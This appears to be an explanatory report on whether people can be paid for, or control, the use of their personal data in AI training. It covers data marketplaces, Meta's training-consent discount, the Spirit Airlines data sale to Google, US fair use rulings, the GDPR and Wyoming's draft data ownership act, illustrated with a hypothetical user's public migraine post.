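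In July 2025 President Trump said AI companies could not be expected to pay every time a model used material it was trained on, because this would require thousands of negotiations. A collective contract with a union could replace many of these negotiations, although the union would still have to decide how to divide the money.

### Prices in 2026

Verb, the newest attempt to pay people directly, opened a data marketplace in August 2026. Users install a tracker on their phones and choose which activities it records, such as shopping or social media use. They set their own price, guided by an estimate from Verb, and can refuse to sell to particular companies. Verb expects AI developers to be the biggest buyers. Axios' *Verb lets you sell your data to AI labs for training* (2026) reports no sale prices and notes that earlier schemes to pay consumers struggled to catch on.

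In 2025 the polling company behind Verb's previous product offered people $50 or more a month to have their phones tracked, according to a report reposted by The Living Library. That is at least $600 a year, about 2,000 times Reddit's licensing income per weekly visitor. The pollster was buying a continuous record of what each person browsed, bought and watched, which it could not scrape from a public website. A pollster needs only a sample of people and would have little use for more phones beyond that, so multiplying $600 by the population would not show what everyone's data would sell for.

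Meta offers customers a discount for letting it train on their data. Tunguz (2026), a venture capitalist, reports the rates for its Muse Spark 1.3 model in *The Ads Model for Prompts Vertically Integrates AI*. Customers who keep their data private pay $1.25 per million tokens (pieces of words) sent to the model and $4.25 per million it produces. Those who consent to training pay $0.10 and $0.20. Someone who sent a million tokens, roughly 750,000 words, and received 100,000 tokens back would save about $1.56 by consenting.

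Tunguz treats the discount as a market price for this kind of data, but it is better evidence of how much revenue Meta will give up for it, because Meta set both rates and may also be using the lower one to win customers from its rivals. The saving also goes to whoever pays the bill. If a business builds an app on the model and accepts the discount, it keeps the money, even though its users' messages may help train Meta's systems.

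Companies have also sold workplace emails and Slack messages to AI developers for six-figure sums, often without the knowledge of the staff who wrote them, according to IBTimes UK's *Companies Are Selling Employees' Private Slack Messages and Emails to Train AI* (2026).

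## Would ownership give people more say over AI training than copyright and privacy law do?

Someone who does not want an AI company to train on her writing can already turn to copyright or privacy law. McCourt would also give her ownership of her personal data. All three could apply to Ana's public post about her migraine treatment. Copyright covers her wording, privacy law covers the fact that she has migraine, and McCourt's proposal would cover the whole post as part of her personal data.

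| | Copyright | Privacy law | Ownership, as McCourt proposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it cover? | Original wording and images, but not facts | Information about an identifiable person | A person's data, including her social graph and AI context |
| Who holds it? | The author, or the employer for work written on the job | The person the information describes | The person the data comes from |
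| Must an AI developer ask first? | Not if the training is fair use | Sometimes, depending on the country and the data | Companies would accept the user's terms, but McCourt has not said how this applies to training |
| What do platform terms sign away? | Users keep the copyright but license the platform to use their work | Users agree to listed uses, though some rights survive | Users would write the terms |

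Platform terms often matter more than the law behind them. Jim Harper of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, studied such contracts in *Personal Information is Property* (2024). He concluded that they generally let the provider possess and use customers' information, while customers mostly keep the right to exclude everyone else. Copyright licences work similarly. Reddit's users license their posts to the company, which can then sell access to AI developers without asking each writer. If a developer trains on a user's post under a licence like that, the user has little to sue over. A developer that scrapes the post without a licence has to rely on fair use.

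### What US courts have decided about copyright

Judges decide fair use case by case, weighing the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much the defendant copied and the effect on the work's market. *Does Copyright Law Lose to National Security?* (Shimel, 2026) reviews the main AI rulings from the viewpoint of a publisher who objects to unpaid training. In February 2025 a federal court rejected fair use for Ross Intelligence, which had used summaries from the legal database Westlaw to build a competing service. That June, Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training on lawfully acquired books was fair use because it was "exceedingly transformative", meaning that it used the books for a very different purpose. Meta won a similar case the same month, but only because the authors who sued had too little evidence that its models would flood the market for their books. Judge Vince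 Chhabria warned that better evidence could produce the opposite result.

Alsup did not excuse Anthropic for allegedly downloading millions of books from pirate libraries. The company settled that part of the case for $1.5 billion, and a judge gave final approval in July 2026. The settlement covers about 500,000 titles, or roughly $3,000 each before legal fees. That figure is a poor guide to what training data is worth, because Anthropic was paying to avoid a trial over piracy. The settlement left the ruling on training in place.

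Ana has a weaker case than those authors do. A crawler would have copied her post from an open web page. She never sold her posts, so she would struggle to show that a chatbot had reduced the market for them. US law also requires American authors to register a work before they sue over it, and hardly anyone registers a social media post.

The largest pending case combines claims by The New York Times and others against OpenAI and Microsoft. On 1 September 2026 the Justice Department told the court that training should not expose developers to broad liability, as Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case* reports. The department argued that restrictions could help China overtake the US in AI. The judge does not have to follow this advice. In October news organisations asked him not to find fair use, according to Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair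 Use Arguments*. As of 2 November, publishers asserting rights in 10.8 million works were still waiting for a decision, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

The department also argued that licensing could favour the richest technology companies. McCourt's proposal has the same difficulty, because the few companies he objects to having all the data are those that could most easily afford to pay everyone for it. The White House's policy framework of March 2026 leaves room for Congress to help set up licensing systems or collective-rights organisations, though it advises Congress not to decide when a developer needs a licence.

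All three claims are hard to enforce if Ana can't find out what a company trained on. Shimel describes two bills that would help copyright owners. The TRAIN Act would let them demand training records if they had good reason to think a developer had used their work, and the CLEAR Act would create a public database of copyrighted training material. Neither had become law by September 2026. Both are based on copyright, so they might not help someone whose complaint is about the facts in a post.

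### Privacy law and public posts

Privacy law could protect the fact that Ana had a migraine, even if another writer had reported it in different words. In the US, though, she may lose that protection by posting about it publicly. California's privacy law, for example, excludes information that people have made available to the general public. *The Great Scrape* points out that the EU's GDPR largely protects public information.

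But the GDPR doesn't always require consent. A company can rely on its "legitimate interests" if it needs the data for a lawful purpose and the person's interests do not outweigh that purpose. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, said AI developers could use this basis for training, subject to a case-by-case test. A court in Cologne applied similar reasoning in May 2025, when it refused to stop Meta from training on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta did not have to ask users first, although they could object.

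Health information has stronger protection. A company normally needs explicit consent or another specific exception to use it, and one exception covers information that the person has "manifestly made public" herself. That exception may well cover Ana's post, but it would not cover a post her friend made about the migraine without telling her.

### Project Liberty on scraping and licensing

*It's time for the web's next business model*, a September 2025 newsletter from Project Liberty, says AI companies scrape the web "often without permission or compensation". It focuses mainly on publishers, which lose visitors and advertising income when chatbots answer questions using material from their sites. It warns that this could leave nobody with a reason to produce the material AI companies depend on.

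The newsletter lists several ways to pay for content, including licensing deals, a share of advertising revenue and a Cloudflare service that lets publishers block AI crawlers or charge them for each request. Most of the money would go to whoever runs the website. If a social network charged crawlers for Ana's post, she would receive money only if the network chose to share it. The newsletter's only item about individuals selling their own data mentions Frequency but does not explain how a sale would work.

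Project Liberty also calls for regulation "to enforce intellectual property rights" and keep AI companies within established law. It does not say whether training on scraped work breaks that law. OpenAI, which says its training is fair use, could therefore support this proposal, and so could the newspapers suing OpenAI.

McCourt himself does not appear to have taken a public position on copyright or fair use in AI training. The newsletter quotes him once, on the concentration of "our data and power in the hands of a few".

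### Spirit Airlines' emails

Spirit Airlines, a US budget carrier, shut down in May 2026. In August, Google won an auction for the airline's emails, chats, spreadsheets and other data with a $10 million bid, according to Law360's *Google To Pay $10M For Spirit Airlines Data To Help AI Models*. Google plans to use the data to train AI. The data includes about 100 million emails and 500 million Microsoft Teams messages, so the price comes to less than two cents a message. The money goes to the bankrupt company's estate, not to the people who wrote the messages.

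Suppose one of these messages is from a flight attendant who asked her manager for a lighter schedule because of her migraines. Copyright would not help her, because US law generally gives an employer the copyright in what its staff write as part of their jobs, so Spirit could sell or license the text. A passenger who had emailed a complaint would own the copyright in it, but Google could argue that training on it was fair use.

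Privacy objections changed the terms of Spirit Airlines' data sale to Google. The flight attendants' union went to court, and more than 120 members of Congress wanted employee records left out, according to IBTimes UK's *100M Emails, 500M Chats* (2026). The union withdrew its objection on 9 November after Google agreed to exclude medical data, drug and alcohol test results, disciplinary records and identity documents. Google also promised not to re-identify anyone and agreed to let an independent assessor, chosen jointly with the union, check the de-identified data. Judge Sean Lane approved the sale on 17 November, according to *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google* (Smalley, 2026).

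The flight attendant therefore got some protection without anyone asking for her consent, and her union probably won more than she could have alone. It will still be easier to exclude a folder of sick notes than one line of medical information in a chat, and Arjun Bhatnagar, who runs the privacy company Cloaked, told Smalley that someone always finds a way to reconnect data like this. Passengers had no union, although *Google gets approval to buy Spirit Airlines data for AI training* (Broderick, 2026) reports that the sale also includes booking and frequent-flyer information.

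McCourt's statements are too general to show what ownership would have changed, but the Wyoming Legislature's draft Personal Data Ownership Act is specific enough to use as an example. Under the draft, an employer would have a licence to use an employee's personal data only until the job ends, and would then have to delete whatever the law does not require it to keep. A bankrupt company could not sell Wyoming residents' personal data to pay its creditors.

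This might not give the flight attendant a veto even if she lived in Wyoming, because the draft does not treat properly de-identified data as personal data. A written opinion from a qualified independent expert creates a presumption that data has been properly de-identified. Google's agreement has a similar safeguard. The draft also bars employers from processing staff data for commercial purposes beyond running the workplace. If a court held that this ban covered de-identifying messages in order to sell them, Spirit would have needed her permission. Otherwise, the sale could have gone ahead much as it did.

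### Would asking first work?

Brookings' *The case for consent in the AI data gold rush* (2025) argues that AI developers should need explicit, opt-in consent from copyright holders. Copyright traditionally requires people to ask before they copy, but an opt-out system makes owners act to keep a right they already have. The EU has moved towards an opt-out system. Its 2019 copyright directive allows commercial text and data mining unless the owner has reserved their rights, for instance in a machine-readable form.

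Site owners can already refuse particular crawlers through robots.txt, a file that lists which crawlers may visit a site. They cannot use it to set conditions on what a permitted crawler does with the text, and crawlers can ignore it. Brookings argues that a legal duty to get consent would make companies build something better, as US copyright law led YouTube to create Content ID, its system for detecting copyrighted material. McCourt expects the technology to come first, but the Content ID example suggests that companies may not build or adopt permission systems until a law gives them a reason to.

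Brookings also supports opt-in by saying that the GDPR requires users to opt in to data collection, but this is less convincing because companies can often rely on legitimate interests instead. Consent from copyright holders could also bypass the people McCourt has in mind, because a platform with a broad enough licence could consent to training on behalf of all its users.

*The Great Scrape*, by privacy scholars Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog, argues that scraping violates nearly every principle of privacy law, including transparency, choice, deletion and limits on reusing data for new purposes. Most lawsuits over scraping are between companies, and courts rarely consider the interests of the people whose information is at stake. Yet Solove and Hartzog oppose a complete ban, which would damage search engines, journalism and research. They would require a legitimate basis for scraping,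 encourage it where it serves the public interest and restrict harmful or risky uses. They would also require websites to protect personal data from scrapers.

Their approach does not depend on asking each person. Solove has argued since 2013 that individual consent fails at scale because too many companies use people's data for anyone to deal with them all. If 1,000 AI developers each sent Ana a request and she spent five minutes on each, she would need about 83 hours to answer them. She would also have to guess what each company might infer by combining her data with other data. The Institute's 2024 report on the fair data economy also criticizes past consent models. A data cooperative could make most of these decisions for her, but she would have to rely on its judgement.

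Some defenders of AI companies use the same practical problem to argue for free access. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), filed in the OpenAI case that October, argues that licensing content at internet scale is impossible and that training is fair use. Solove and Hartzog would have the law restrict some scraping even though developers can't ask everyone for consent. So even if universal consent is impossible, that doesn't settle whether developers should be free to train on whatever they can find.

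### Should personal data be property?

Harper (2026) writes in *Personal Information as Property in the Mountain West*, published in November, that "personal information is property." In *Some Property Rights Archaeology*, Harper (2025) argues that property rights in information are already evolving, and that calling this a bad idea is like calling a rainstorm a bad idea. Harper doesn't regard the claim mainly as a proposal, but does think the development is a good one.

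Even if this view is right, it may give Ana little new control over training. If today's contracts already divide up property rights, as Harper argues, she has already given her platform the right to use her data. She would need a different contract, which is what McCourt wants, or a law limiting which rights she can give up by contract.

AEI's debate announcement, *Privacy and Property Smackdown*, contrasts Harper's view with that of Jane Bambauer, a University of Florida law professor who wants to take property out of privacy law. Bambauer (2024) describes an alternative in which people cannot generally stop others from collecting or using information about them, but the law protects them from unjustified risks and misuse. Under a property rule, Ana could stop a developer from using her data even if the training would never affect her. Under Bambauer's alternative, she would have a complaint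 if the model was likely to reveal her migraine to an employer, but probably not if it only learned grammar from her post.

Solove objects to ownership because it would let people sell their data. In a post on the TeachPrivacy blog, he warns that people can't value their data accurately and may sell it for too little. He also thinks companies might feel entitled to use data more widely once they had "purchased" it. Someone might accept a few dollars for their health history today and find in ten years that an insurer could buy it.

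A legislature can respond by banning the sale of some rights. Wyoming's draft would limit licences for health data to a year and let Ana cancel one at any time without penalty. She could not sign away her right to cancel or to demand deletion, and nobody could license identifiable genetic data commercially. This partly reconciles McCourt's claim that control of data is a human right with his claim that it is a property right. It would also reduce what Ana could earn, since a developer will pay less for data that it might lose at any time.

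In any case, cancelling might not undo training that had already happened. The draft would require a company to remove or minimise Ana's data in a trained model only as far as this was commercially reasonable. She would own data derived from hers, but the draft excludes general models from this unless they can be linked to an identifiable person. She could stop the company from training its next model on her diary, but the company might keep the model it had already trained.

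Shared data is harder to fit into an ownership law. A message in which one flight attendant complains about another's sick leave has a sender, a recipient and a subject. The Wyoming Legislature's draft makes personal data the property of the person it relates to, so the message would seem to belong partly to the sender and partly to her colleague. If one wanted to license it and the other wanted it deleted, a court would have to choose between them or remove so much of the message that little was left.

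Ownership could also restrict speech, because the right to control facts about oneself is partly a right to stop others from repeating them. In 2011 the US Supreme Court struck down, on free-speech grounds, a Vermont law that barred pharmacies from selling doctors' prescribing records for marketing without the doctors' consent. In *Groundbreaking Bill Would Give Wyoming Residents Property Rights Over Their Data*, McFarland (2026) reports that Wyoming Senator Barry Crago raised a similar concern during a discussion of licence-plate cameras, when he asked whether the state could constitutionally stop private companies from recording and keeping data. Senator Chris Rothfuss, who presented the ownership bill, suggested that property rights might provide a "hook".

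The draft has exceptions for journalism, commentary and scholarship, but is stricter with some medical research. A scientist who wanted to use identifiable records without a licence or each person's authorisation would need an ethics board to agree that de-identified data was not enough. This is a reasonable safeguard for a small study, but it could slow work that links the records of millions of patients.

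Another exception covers anything a person has deliberately published. A company could process Ana's public post without a licence as long as it did not target her identity, build a profile of her or produce output that impersonated her or could be attributed to her. Ordinary language-model training would probably meet these conditions. Although Rothfuss told colleagues that the bill would be "far and away the strongest privacy right on the planet", it would still let an AI developer scrape Ana's migraine post and train on it without asking her.
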